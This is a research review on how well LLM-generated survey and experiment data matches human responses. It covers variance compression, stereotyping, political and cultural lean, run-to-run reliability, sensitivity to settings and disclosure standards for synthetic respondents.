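All the models so far were general assistants. Binz and colleagues instead trained a model on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes how they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a form of LoRA, the method used in the lock-in study. The training data, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, recorded trial by trial.

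The main test was how well Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the chosen option a probability of 80% scores 0.22, and one that guesses between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored better than the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also did well on experiments left out of its training, including some with a new cover story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar subject.

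Predicting the next choice is easier than simulating an experiment, though. Someone who has picked the same slot machine ten times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without knowing how a treatment would change the person's behavior. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices, basing each one on its own earlier choices. This is a harder test and closer to what a researcher without participants would need.

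Psychologists have mostly objected to the team's claims about what Centaur represents. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads away from a unified theory of cognition and toward a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". According to Pirolli, the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the journal version softened this claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise disputes that matching people's choices shows that a model works as the mind does. It also argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data closely.

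A researcher who only wants a table of realistic choices doesn't need an explanation of them, so the point about training data matters more. Centaur may predict a new experiment well if it resembles the 160 in Psych-101, but otherwise its past accuracy is a poor guide. The *BehaviorBench* comparison, where Centaur ranked second or last depending on the prompting method, also suggests that its accuracy depends on the task.

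The journal version nevertheless says that Centaur can simulate behavior "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Hullman and colleagues use this as an example of a common inference, that simulations which match human results in some experiments can be trusted in others. They argue that such agreement cannot rule out systematic bias in the next experiment. They think simulation can be useful before the human study, for finding faults in a design or choosing which version to run.

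An average success rate can hide consistent errors. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of field experiments, which study treatments in everyday settings instead of a survey or laboratory. The predictions were right 78% of the time overall, but they were right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking the model again would therefore not expose the mistakes, and a researcher with a new treatment cannot tell which group it belongs to without testing it on people.

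## Which systematic biases do generated datasets carry?

A systematic bias is an error that generating more rows does not remove. The best documented one is that generated people differ too little from one another.

### Too little variety

People with the same profile often disagree. The total variance of their answers therefore has two parts:

total variance = variance between the averages of different profiles + average variance within a profile.

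Variance compression means that generated data varies less than human data. Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 among human respondents, so its variance is 4. If 20% of that variance lies between profiles and 80% within them, the two parts are 0.8 and 3.2. A model that gives everyone with the same profile that profile's true average loses all the variance within profiles. The generated column then has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89, about 45% of the human figure. Comparing averages would not reveal this, because the averages for the country and for every group are still right.

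Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as participants in the ANES voter survey and rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every generated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Tastes without distinction* (2026). That is a lenient standard. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 25, an average can be 24 points off and still pass. The generated ratings also varied less than the human ones, and regressing them on demographics often led to different conclusions than the human data did.

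Later tests also found that generated data varied less than human data. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the median ratio of generated to human standard deviation was 0.49 in the SocSci210 dataset, 0.63 in a megastudy and 0.58 in Twin-2K-500. The SocSci210 figure leaves out 28 outcomes for which the model gave every participant the same answer. The ratio was 0.99 for ANES, but based on only four questions.

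A ratio close to 1 can also result from two errors that offset each other. Suchecki and Florès, who built personas from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, split the variance of the answers into the two parts. The table gives averages over 15 questions, with the total human variance set to 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
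| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Approximate standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini lost about two thirds of the variation among people with the same profile. It made up for most of that loss by placing different profiles too far apart, so its overall standard deviation was only 7% too low, an error many researchers would accept. Both models also concentrated their answers on one option, with the most common answer to a question making up 46% of generated replies on average, compared with 30% of human ones.

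The answers of small models can vary too little for a different reason. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, asked two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters 42 questions from the same European survey. The answers from the better one, Qwen 2.5-7B, had about 60% of the human standard deviation. When Wang ran the simulation a second time, 95% of the variation within countries turned out to be random differences between runs. The persona had almost no influence on the answer, whereas in the test by Suchecki and Florès it had far too much. The standard deviation was too low in both studies, so a researcher can't use it to identify which of these faults a model has, but can do so by asking every persona the same question twice.

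### Instruction tuning and contested questions

Part of the cause is instruction tuning, which also made models worse at drawing from stated probabilities in tests by Jang and colleagues. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how instruction tuning affects predictions of human answers. It combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices, and had 45 models estimate the share of people who chose each option. A score of 100 means the model matched the human shares, and 0 means it did no better than giving every option an equal share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8.

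Researchers compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. They sorted the questions by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over the options. Where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as entropy rose (correlation −0.94) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76 to 24 split on a yes/no question. On more evenly divided questions, the untuned versions scored higher.

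Hu and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training penalizes or rewards. A model trained to predict text is penalized heavily when it gives almost no probability to something people do write, so it learns to give some probability to every common opinion. Tuning with human feedback rewards replies that raters like, so a model can earn a high reward by always giving the reply they like most.

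Suppose 60% of people answer "yes", the untuned model also gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and tuning multiplies the odds of "yes" by seven. The model's probability rises to 91%, which is 31 points too high. If both figures had started at 95%, the same tuning would raise the model's probability to 99%, only 4 points too high.

Tuning still helped on balance. Hu and colleagues estimated that it raised the average score by 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers. The loss may be larger for researchers who collect one answer per persona, because Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state percentages, which works much better for those models than sampling.

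Researchers have few ways to get the benefit of tuning without losing variety. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, kept more of the human spread and did better than the untuned Llama model it started from, but it scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Longer reasoning did not help either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with it. Larger models did better, but each further gain required a much bigger increase in size.

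Personas seem to help most on questions where people's answers vary widely. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which used four surveys, models given personas predicted answers better on these questions than on questions where answers varied little. Without personas, the models did better on the questions with little variation. Researchers may therefore gain little from using personas on questions where almost everyone agrees.

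### Why added noise is a poor repair

Raising the temperature or instructing the model to avoid stereotypes widens the spread of answers. But both mostly add randomness, while much of the missing variety consists of stable differences between people. For example, a person who is less satisfied with life than others of the same age and income will probably still be less satisfied next week.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compared LLM personas with Americans who had answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. On a given question, 8.1% of the Americans moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Personas answered by Qwen3.8-27B, with a higher temperature, more backstory or an instruction to hold mixed views, switched sides in 15 to 18% of cases. A repeated survey simulated with these personas would show about twice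 as much opinion change as there really was.

### Flattened and caricatured groups

A model can flatten a group by losing the variety within it, or caricature the group by exaggerating how it differs from others. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group flattened the group, and that the answers could resemble what outsiders say about the group more than what members say about themselves. One likely reason is that people rarely state their race or sex when they give an opinion online, so much of the text that names a group is written by outsiders.

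Flattening and caricature often occur together. In the study of latent-predisposition personas, each persona included a real person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table compares the simulated answers with human ones, and a value of 1 means they match. The ranges for the two open models cover three US surveys, while GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered one of them.

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
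|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the worst result on every measure, which shows that a recent frontier model can still stereotype badly. However, it answered all the questions in a single call, unlike the other two models, so the comparison is not evidence that stronger models stereotype more.

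Similar biases appear outside politics, in musical taste. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 participants in a 2012 US survey, which asked whether people liked each of 17 genres. The simulated people liked more genres than the real participants did. Their tastes also differed too much by gender and race, and differed by class in ways that real Americans' tastes no longer do.

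In SimBench, the models' scores fell when they had to predict the answers of a particular group instead of the whole population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religiosity, 5.0 for political groups and 4.5 for income groups, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop should be smaller on ordinary questions.

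Researchers who need figures for subgroups may do better without an LLM. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on topics from health to crime. The models' figures for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

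### Why Pew and Verasight found opposite errors

Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's THESEUS pipeline instead made Democrats and Republicans too similar, and its simulated Senate voters also differed too little between groups.

One possible bias is that models exaggerate differences by race or age and understate differences by party. The table above is evidence against the claim about party, because all three models overstated the gap between the parties.

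The way researchers build the personas may better explain why the gaps between parties differ across studies. THESEUS predicted each person's party and past vote separately, which probably blurred the line between the parties. The latent-predisposition study used each person's own party and ideology, which usually agree, and its gaps between the parties were too wide. Pew's twins were also based on real people.

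The way researchers record answers could matter as much. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 30 points, and the model gives probabilities of 65% and 45%, which are slightly too close to 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 20 points. If each persona instead gives only its most likely answer, every Democrat supports the policy and every Republican opposes it, so the gap is 100 points. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about whether it shrinks or exaggerates differences between groups.

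Verasight's two pipelines averaged stated probabilities. Pew measured how often its twins' answers matched those of their real counterparts, which suggests that each twin gave a single answer. But the recording method cannot be the whole explanation, because party gaps were still 1.4 to 1.8 times too wide in the latent-predisposition study, where a program drew the open models' answers at random from their probabilities.

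The bias also depends on the question. Ratto found that models compress group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and that they rarely identify which groups differ most. For example, the models erased real differences in access to services but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions.

The European data suggest a possible reason. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona accounted for about five times as much variation in both models' answers as in people's. The persona included how much the person valued following rules, and GPT-5-mini relied heavily on such closely related facts. On interest in politics, the persona accounted for at most half as much variation as in people's answers. None of the 21 personal values in the prompt concerned interest in politics, and nearly every persona got the same answer.

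Pew and Verasight used different personas, questions and ways of recording answers, so their results do not conflict. A researcher could find out how much each difference matters by changing one at a time with the same people. Until someone does, there is no general factor for widening or narrowing simulated gaps. Human figures for each party can correct the gap between parties, but the simulated people within each party remain too alike.

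### Cultural and political lean

Without assigning a persona, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, better educated and politically liberal people. Later work cited in *Synthetic social data* (2025) also found that ChatGPT leaned liberal. Other researchers compared countries and found that models' default answers are closest to those of Western and English-speaking populations.

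Giving the model a persona did not remove this lean in the European test, though in principle it should, because the model then answers as someone else. For each of the 15 questions, Suchecki and Florès subtracted the average real answer from the average simulated one and divided by the human standard deviation. The table gives some of the results, where a positive number means the simulated people agreed more than the real ones.

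| Attitude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Personally responsible for reducing climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| Government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Religious | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Children should learn obedience | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |
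| Satisfied with life | −0.09 | +0.02 |

On a scale with a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is one point. The two models' answers shifted in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, toward more political engagement, more concern for the climate and less respect for authority. These are mostly liberal positions, but many are also answers that people give to make a good impression, and earlier research found that models favor such answers when a prompt looks like a test. The data cannot show whether the shifts come from a liberal bias or from a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

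The rows on trust and immigrants matter most when choosing a model, because the models are about one standard deviation apart on both and are biased in opposite directions. A correction that works for one model would make the other worse.

#### What a country's name contributes

Researchers who simulate several countries need the model to rank them correctly. For each question in the European Social Survey, Wang correlated the simulated averages of 30 countries with the real ones. The median correlation was −0.03 when the personas included only gender, age and birth year. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and personas with only the country's name did just as well. Adding more detail did not consistently improve the correlation, and details about politics or income sometimes lowered it.

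Wang concludes that a country's name triggers one general assumption about that country, which details about the respondent barely change. The assumption might come from published survey results or from stereotypes, and a correlation cannot show which. Even with full respondent profiles, the simulated countries differed from one another only about a quarter as much as the real ones.

Suchecki and Florès found that country mattered less for their models' answers than for real people's. Country accounted for 32% of the persona's explanatory power for human answers, but 14% for Gemini's and 9% for GPT-5-mini's. The personas also included personal values, and the models relied on those instead. Together, the two studies suggest that a model uses the country when the prompt contains little other information about the person and neglects it when the prompt contains facts worded more like the question.

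Predicting each country from the average of its neighbors did better than Wang's models. It gave a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.44 for Qwen with full profiles, and an error of 5.6% of the scale instead of 18%. This method requires survey results from the neighboring countries. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so frontier models may do better.

An apparent cultural bias can also come from the answer format. Qwen ranked the countries in roughly reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was worst, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, a low number meant agreement, but the prompt gave only a range such as 1 to 5. When Wang labeled both ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the ranking on most of these questions instead of making it worse. A researcher who finds an unexpected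 bias should therefore check the scale first.

#### High accuracy in Chile

High accuracy does not prove that a model captures a country's public opinion. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared generated answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a 2024 Chilean survey. Results were excellent on questions about trust, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each correctly predicted 94.0% of answers about trust in political parties.

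The three models also had identical precision (0.883) and F1 scores (0.911). A program that gives everyone the most common answer would get exactly these scores. If 94% of people choose that answer, the program's accuracy is 94%, its weighted precision is 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.883, and its F1 score is 0.911. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also got the scores of a constant answer on trust in Congress. The models probably learned only that Chileans distrust their politicians. Accuracy was between 44% and 55% on the state of the economy, where opinion was more divided.

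The team also compared GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores across groups. The score was 3.4 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for those under 30, but did not clearly differ between men and women or between urban and rural people. These scores are weak evidence about political lean, because they are based on correct answers and don't reflect the direction of the mistakes. The team also did not compare people by education or class, two of the traits along which Santurkar and colleagues had found that models lean.

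### Answers that are too tidy

Generated datasets contain few people with no opinion or no interest, who are common in real survey data. For example, the generated data in Verasight's first test had too few "don't know" answers.

In the European survey, 20% of people said they were not at all interested in politics. Gemini and GPT-5-mini chose that answer for 0.1% of the same people, and chose "quite interested" for 80% and 89% of them, respectively. The generated data would mislead anyone who used it to estimate turnout or to decide how much a questionnaire should explain. Similarly, on questions that allow several answers, the model in Verasight's test across topics almost never chose some of the options that more than 5% of people had picked.

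It is also hard to get LLMs to give unflattering answers. The five best models in SimBench all did worse than an equal split across the options on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, with scores from −9 to −33. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well suppresses such answers. If so, a generated dataset could contain too few dishonest respondents to study dishonesty.

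Simulated respondents may also be too accurate. A persona who left school at 15 can answer a quiz question correctly because the model can. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated people were too rational and made too few human mistakes. Asking the model what share of people would choose each answer seems to reduce the problem. When Hu and colleagues did this with factual questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57 on one dataset and 53 on another, well above its overall score. With this prompt, the model has to predict mistakes, which is easier than making them in character.

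### Opinions that fit together too well

In the table on the parties, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate change and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in people's answers. The latent-predisposition study explains this with political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 theory that most citizens form their views one issue at a time and only those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set. A persona described as a "strong Republican" makes the model answer every question as a consistent partisan, so the generated public consists almost entirely of people who follow the party line.

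The European answers had the same fault even though the prompt named no party. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent directions the answers to their 15 questions varied along, and found nearly ten for real people and about five for each model.

A researcher could use such a table to estimate support for a single policy, but it would leave out many people with mixed views and exaggerate how well one opinion predicts another. That exaggeration matters to a campaign that wants to know which Republicans support a climate policy.

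#### Giving each persona its own exceptions

Since noise is a poor repair, the same study gave each persona lasting peculiarities. The researchers' program drew three things at random for each one:

1. how closely the person follows politics
2. how important each of six values is to the person, such as tradition or security
3. on which issues the person departs from the party line, and in which direction.

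One persona was a strong Democrat who rarely followed politics and was somewhat more conservative on climate change than others with the same general politics. Personas who followed politics less had more such exceptions, in line with Converse's theory. The program then sharpened the model's probabilities so that each persona answered consistently, and adjusted the answers to match human totals within each party.

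The result was closer to real opinion but still clearly different from it. With Qwen3.8-27B on one survey, the error in the correlation table was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative that answered about as consistently. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The method also had the lowest error on the other two surveys and with Gemma 4.

The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which applied each exception to every question on an issue and so made those answers too similar. Once the program had matched the totals within each party, a plain instruction to hold mixed views had a lower error than the method (1.91 against 2.22). The method also requires human results for each party, and the researcher has to name every issue in advance because an exception on one issue does not carry over to others.

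The study also tested how personas react to news stories, such as a report about crime shown before a question on spending. The stories moved real people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Qwen's answers moved by 0.64 for ordinary personas and by 0.39 to 0.48 for personas with exceptions. Personas with stable views of their own were therefore harder to sway, but their answers still moved about four to five times as much as real people's.

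### Skew in the example rows

Tables generated from example rows can also inherit bias from those rows. Recasens and colleagues found that a group's share in the output rose linearly with its share in the examples, and more steeply when there were more examples. This held for both race and sex, although changing the share of women shifted the table as a whole less. The usual advice to add examples to make a table more realistic is good only if the examples are representative.

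Small samples are often skewed by chance. If 20% of a population belongs to a minority, that minority will usually make up between 11% and 29% of a random sample of 80 people. A model that closely follows such a sample will repeat its error throughout the generated table.

Telling the model how many rows to write for each group can correct the size of the groups, but not the relations within them. In one experiment, the prompt asked for equal numbers of Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The examples gave high incomes more often to Black women and White men, and less often to the other two groups. Granite-8B, the model in this test, reproduced the pattern, and did so more strongly with more examples. Suppose the shares with a high income were these:

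| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| White | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate checks by sex and by race find no difference. Only a check of the four combinations of sex and race shows that the table is badly wrong, and few researchers test combinations of three columns.

Recasens and colleagues also tried to remove the skew by preprocessing the examples and adding instructions to the prompt. Both methods reduced it but didn't reliably remove it, and skewed relations between several columns could remain even when the groups had equal outcomes overall. If a census gives the true shares, researchers can choose example rows that match them, and the model will follow those shares. For a relation that no census reports, such as the one between income and life satisfaction among older women without a degree, they need enough real rows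 to check whether the examples show it correctly.

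## Does the same procedure produce the same data twice?

If a researcher generates the table of 1,000 adults three times in a month and average life satisfaction comes out at 6.9, 6.9 and 6.8, the procedure is reliable because the results are almost the same. If the country's true average is 6.2, the procedure is not valid, because the results are wrong. A program that wrote 7 in every row would also be perfectly reliable without being valid.

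Repeating a simulation is still worthwhile because it can reveal an error. If two runs give 6.9 and 5.8, at least one of them is off by 0.55 points or more, whatever the true value is. Agreement between runs proves much less, because both can be wrong in the same way.

Generated answers can also be too stable. People change some of their answers when asked the same questions again, so the tests proposed in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) count it as an error when a model's answers change less than people's do.

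Measures of how well related answers agree, such as Cronbach's alpha, can also overstate the reliability of generated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 LLMs the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. The LLMs' answers agreed with each other too closely, which can push these measures above what the human data justify. Predictive models trained on the generated answers did worse on real employees than guessing the average (R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for models trained on human answers).

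### One survey in three consecutive weeks

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured reliability and validity in the same study, summarized in *Consistently Wrong* on their research center's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In parallel, they generated 21 datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen. The 24 datasets cover 123 variables and contain 11,648 observations, about 485 each.

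The team compared three ways of generating respondents. The pass rate in the table measures how consistently results recurred from wave to wave. A rate of 1 means they always did.

| Source of the data | Procedure | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | One prompt asks for a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Iterative | The model builds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Two-stage | The model writes a diverse set of personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
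| People | Three samples from Prolific | 0.87 |

The two-stage method was about as repeatable as the human survey. But the more elaborate methods improved repeatability much more than they improved agreement with the human answers, which on average stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the generated conditions.

Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, but a researcher can look up demographics in a census. Opinions of the products, consumer characteristics, multi-question scales and relationships between variables were much less stable, and these are what a company would run the survey to learn.

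Batches may be unstable because the rows in one reply depend on each other, so an odd choice early on can affect many respondents. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in one town, and they calculate how many independent interviews the sample is worth:

effective rows = rows ÷ (1 + (rows per batch − 1) × correlation within a batch).

If 500 rows are generated in batches of 50, and rows in the same batch have a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 145 rows. The standard deviation of the averages between runs would then be almost twice what it would be for 500 independent rows.

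Some of the two-stage method's stability may come from its personas. Reusing the same personas each week removes one source of variation, which makes the results more repeatable but not more accurate. The three waves covered only about two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a provider replaces a model.

### What changes the results

Random sampling changes individual answers more than averages. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gave 500 simulated respondents, each defined by a fixed set of numbers, a personality questionnaire twice, changing only the random draw of the answers. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.69, depending on the model and questionnaire, so about a third of the variation between respondents was sampling noise.

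That noise shifts the average of 500 respondents by only about √(0.34 ÷ 500) = 0.026 standard deviations, so a researcher could repeat the national average almost exactly while many individual respondents' answers changed. Correlations are similar when people take published questionnaires twice (0.65 to 0.85), but those figures also reflect real changes in the people between the two occasions.

#### Wording, order and labels

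Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the effect of wording by asking the questions in English instead of Lithuanian. The models' answers shifted by an average of 0.26 points per question. The overall pattern changed little, with a correlation of 0.89 between answers in the two languages, but a 0.26-point shift could easily be larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure.

Models can also react too little to a change in wording. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* describes a study in which Schröder and colleagues made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, while the models gave nearly identical ratings. A useful test is therefore to reword a question for both people and the model, and check whether their answers move in the same direction and by the same amount.

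The tests by Ahnert and colleagues and by Wang showed that the order and labels of the answer options also affect the answers. Researchers can reduce order effects by varying the order between personas. Suppose two options are equally popular, but 58% of the time a model chooses the one listed first. If every persona sees the same order, the first option wins by 16 points. If half see the reverse order, both options get 50%. This corrects the total, but each simulated person's answer still depends on the order that persona saw.

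#### Personas and models

Adding a persona can change the answers without improving them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without eight facts about a real American. Across more than 70,000 answers, the personas did not clearly improve the overall match with human answers and often made it worse. Results hardly changed for most questions, but they changed a lot for a few questions and for underrepresented groups. The team collected one answer per question and did not measure how much answers varied between runs or rewordings, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

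Changing the model can reverse a finding. In the European test by Suchecki and Florès, one model understated trust in other people and the other overstated it. Ratto also found that models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Bisbee and colleagues got significantly different answers from the same prompt over three months. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn that new system parameters can change a model's results even when the version stays the same. They add that an update may make results more accurate, so a changed result is not necessarily an error.

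Using a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 protects against unannounced changes to the model until the provider withdraws that version. An open model that researchers run themselves changes only when they update it, though it may be weaker than the best commercial models.

### Choosing settings after seeing the results

Many of these choices are defensible, so a researcher can try several and keep the one that gives the wanted result. This is an old problem in research with people, but simulation makes it easier to try many options, because a script can generate 252 samples that would otherwise take 252 rounds of recruitment.

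Cummins measured how much the results can vary, using 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, where people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings toward Black and White Americans. Their scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26.

Four of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort and five ran at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations of model and setting. Cummins tried each with three levels of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions into prompts, for a total of 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations. Cummins used each configuration to simulate all 85 people once.

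Across the 232 combinations that produced a usable figure, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Changing only the temperature could make a large difference, as it did for the GPT-3.5 setup that came closest to the human value:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (human value 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Some of this variation is chance. With 85 rows, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.10, so the gap between temperatures 0 and 1 is too small to distinguish from chance. But chance alone would have put nearly all of the 232 results between about −0.1 and 0.5. Even at temperature 0, where randomness is lowest, the 31 usable combinations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

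The human figure is uncertain too. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26, which is only slightly more. The study is therefore better evidence that settings matter than that simulations do worse than a very small human sample. The combination of settings that outperformed the human halves most often used no demographic information, so it was not simulating different kinds of people.

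No combination was best on every measure. Combinations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the scales.

#### A published result under 66 settings

Cummins also reran the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one survey answer from eleven others. The rerun used 500 of the original respondents and 66 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt style and amount of information. For each combination, Cummins calculated how strongly each pair of answers was related in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of results.

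This correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. It was 0.72 for GPT-3's original answers, so the published result was better than most of the alternatives but not extreme. The prompts presented the same kind of facts in the form of an interview, a short narrative or a bulleted list. Of the ten best combinations, six used the narrative, two the interview and two the list.

The figures cover only 53 of the 66 combinations, because some models refused to predict a person's age, sex or race. Among combinations with complete data for at least 100 people, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the top score of 0.84 must come from a combination with complete data for fewer than 100 of the 500 people. Reporting only the best score would have hidden most of the failures.

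#### Checking the chosen settings on new people

A fairer procedure is to choose the settings using one part of the human data and test them on the rest. Cummins tried this with both datasets. On the two psychological scales, the best combination of settings for one half of the people gave a correlation of 0.169, against 0.165 in the human data. In the other half, the same combination gave −0.02, against 0.357. Each half had only about 42 people, so the close match in the first was probably luck. In the larger political dataset, with 250 people per half, the score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

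Settings that work well for one task may work poorly for another. GPT-3.5 with full information and a temperature of 1.5 was the best choice for the political data, but it ranked in the bottom third for estimating the correlation between the two scales.

Cummins recommends that researchers publicly commit to a purpose, a human benchmark and a measure of success before generating any data, and then report a specification curve, which charts the results from every plausible combination of settings. Since this takes considerable work and also requires some human data, Cummins asks whether the effort would sometimes be better spent collecting more human data.

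### What a study has to record

AAPOR's members changed the association's rules in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers must label cases created with AI, may not call them participants, and should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for AI-created data. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists what researchers must publish with their results, including the sponsor, the exact questions and instructions, the dates, the number of human responses, how any AI responses were generated, which data were excluded, and whether and how people checked the AI's output.

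A study could follow these rules and still be impossible to repeat. They require researchers to describe how they generated the responses, but not specifically to report the model version, the sampling settings or the settings they tried and abandoned. Rothschild and colleagues treat the required items as the minimum for understanding a study. They recommend further disclosures for reproducibility and urge journals to make these a condition of publication. Courtright explains in *Code in Action* that the Insights Association, a trade body for market research, is also reconsidering how its code applies to synthetic respondents.

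To make a simulation repeatable, researchers need to keep at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | A general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time |
| Date of every run | It helps to trace a change that the provider did not announce |
| Full prompts, including personas and the order and labels of options | Small differences in any of these can change the answers |
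| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and rows per call | Default values differ between models and can change |
| Rejected rows, refusals and the rules for excluding them | The remaining rows may come from an unusual subset of personas |
| Every combination of settings tried, with its results | Readers can see whether the reported result is typical |
| All generated rows | Others can reanalyze them even if the model is no longer available |

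Saving the generated rows lets others check the analysis, though not repeat the generation. Cummins could recalculate the 0.72 for GPT-3 from the answers that Argyle and colleagues had generated, without running GPT-3 again.

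## Can a small human sample correct a large generated one?

Agreement between generated and human answers in earlier studies does not guarantee agreement in the next one. Hullman and colleagues call relying on it heuristic validation. The alternative is calibration, in which the researcher asks some people the question under study, measures the error in the generated answers, and corrects the estimate for it. If stated assumptions hold, the corrected estimate has a valid margin of error.

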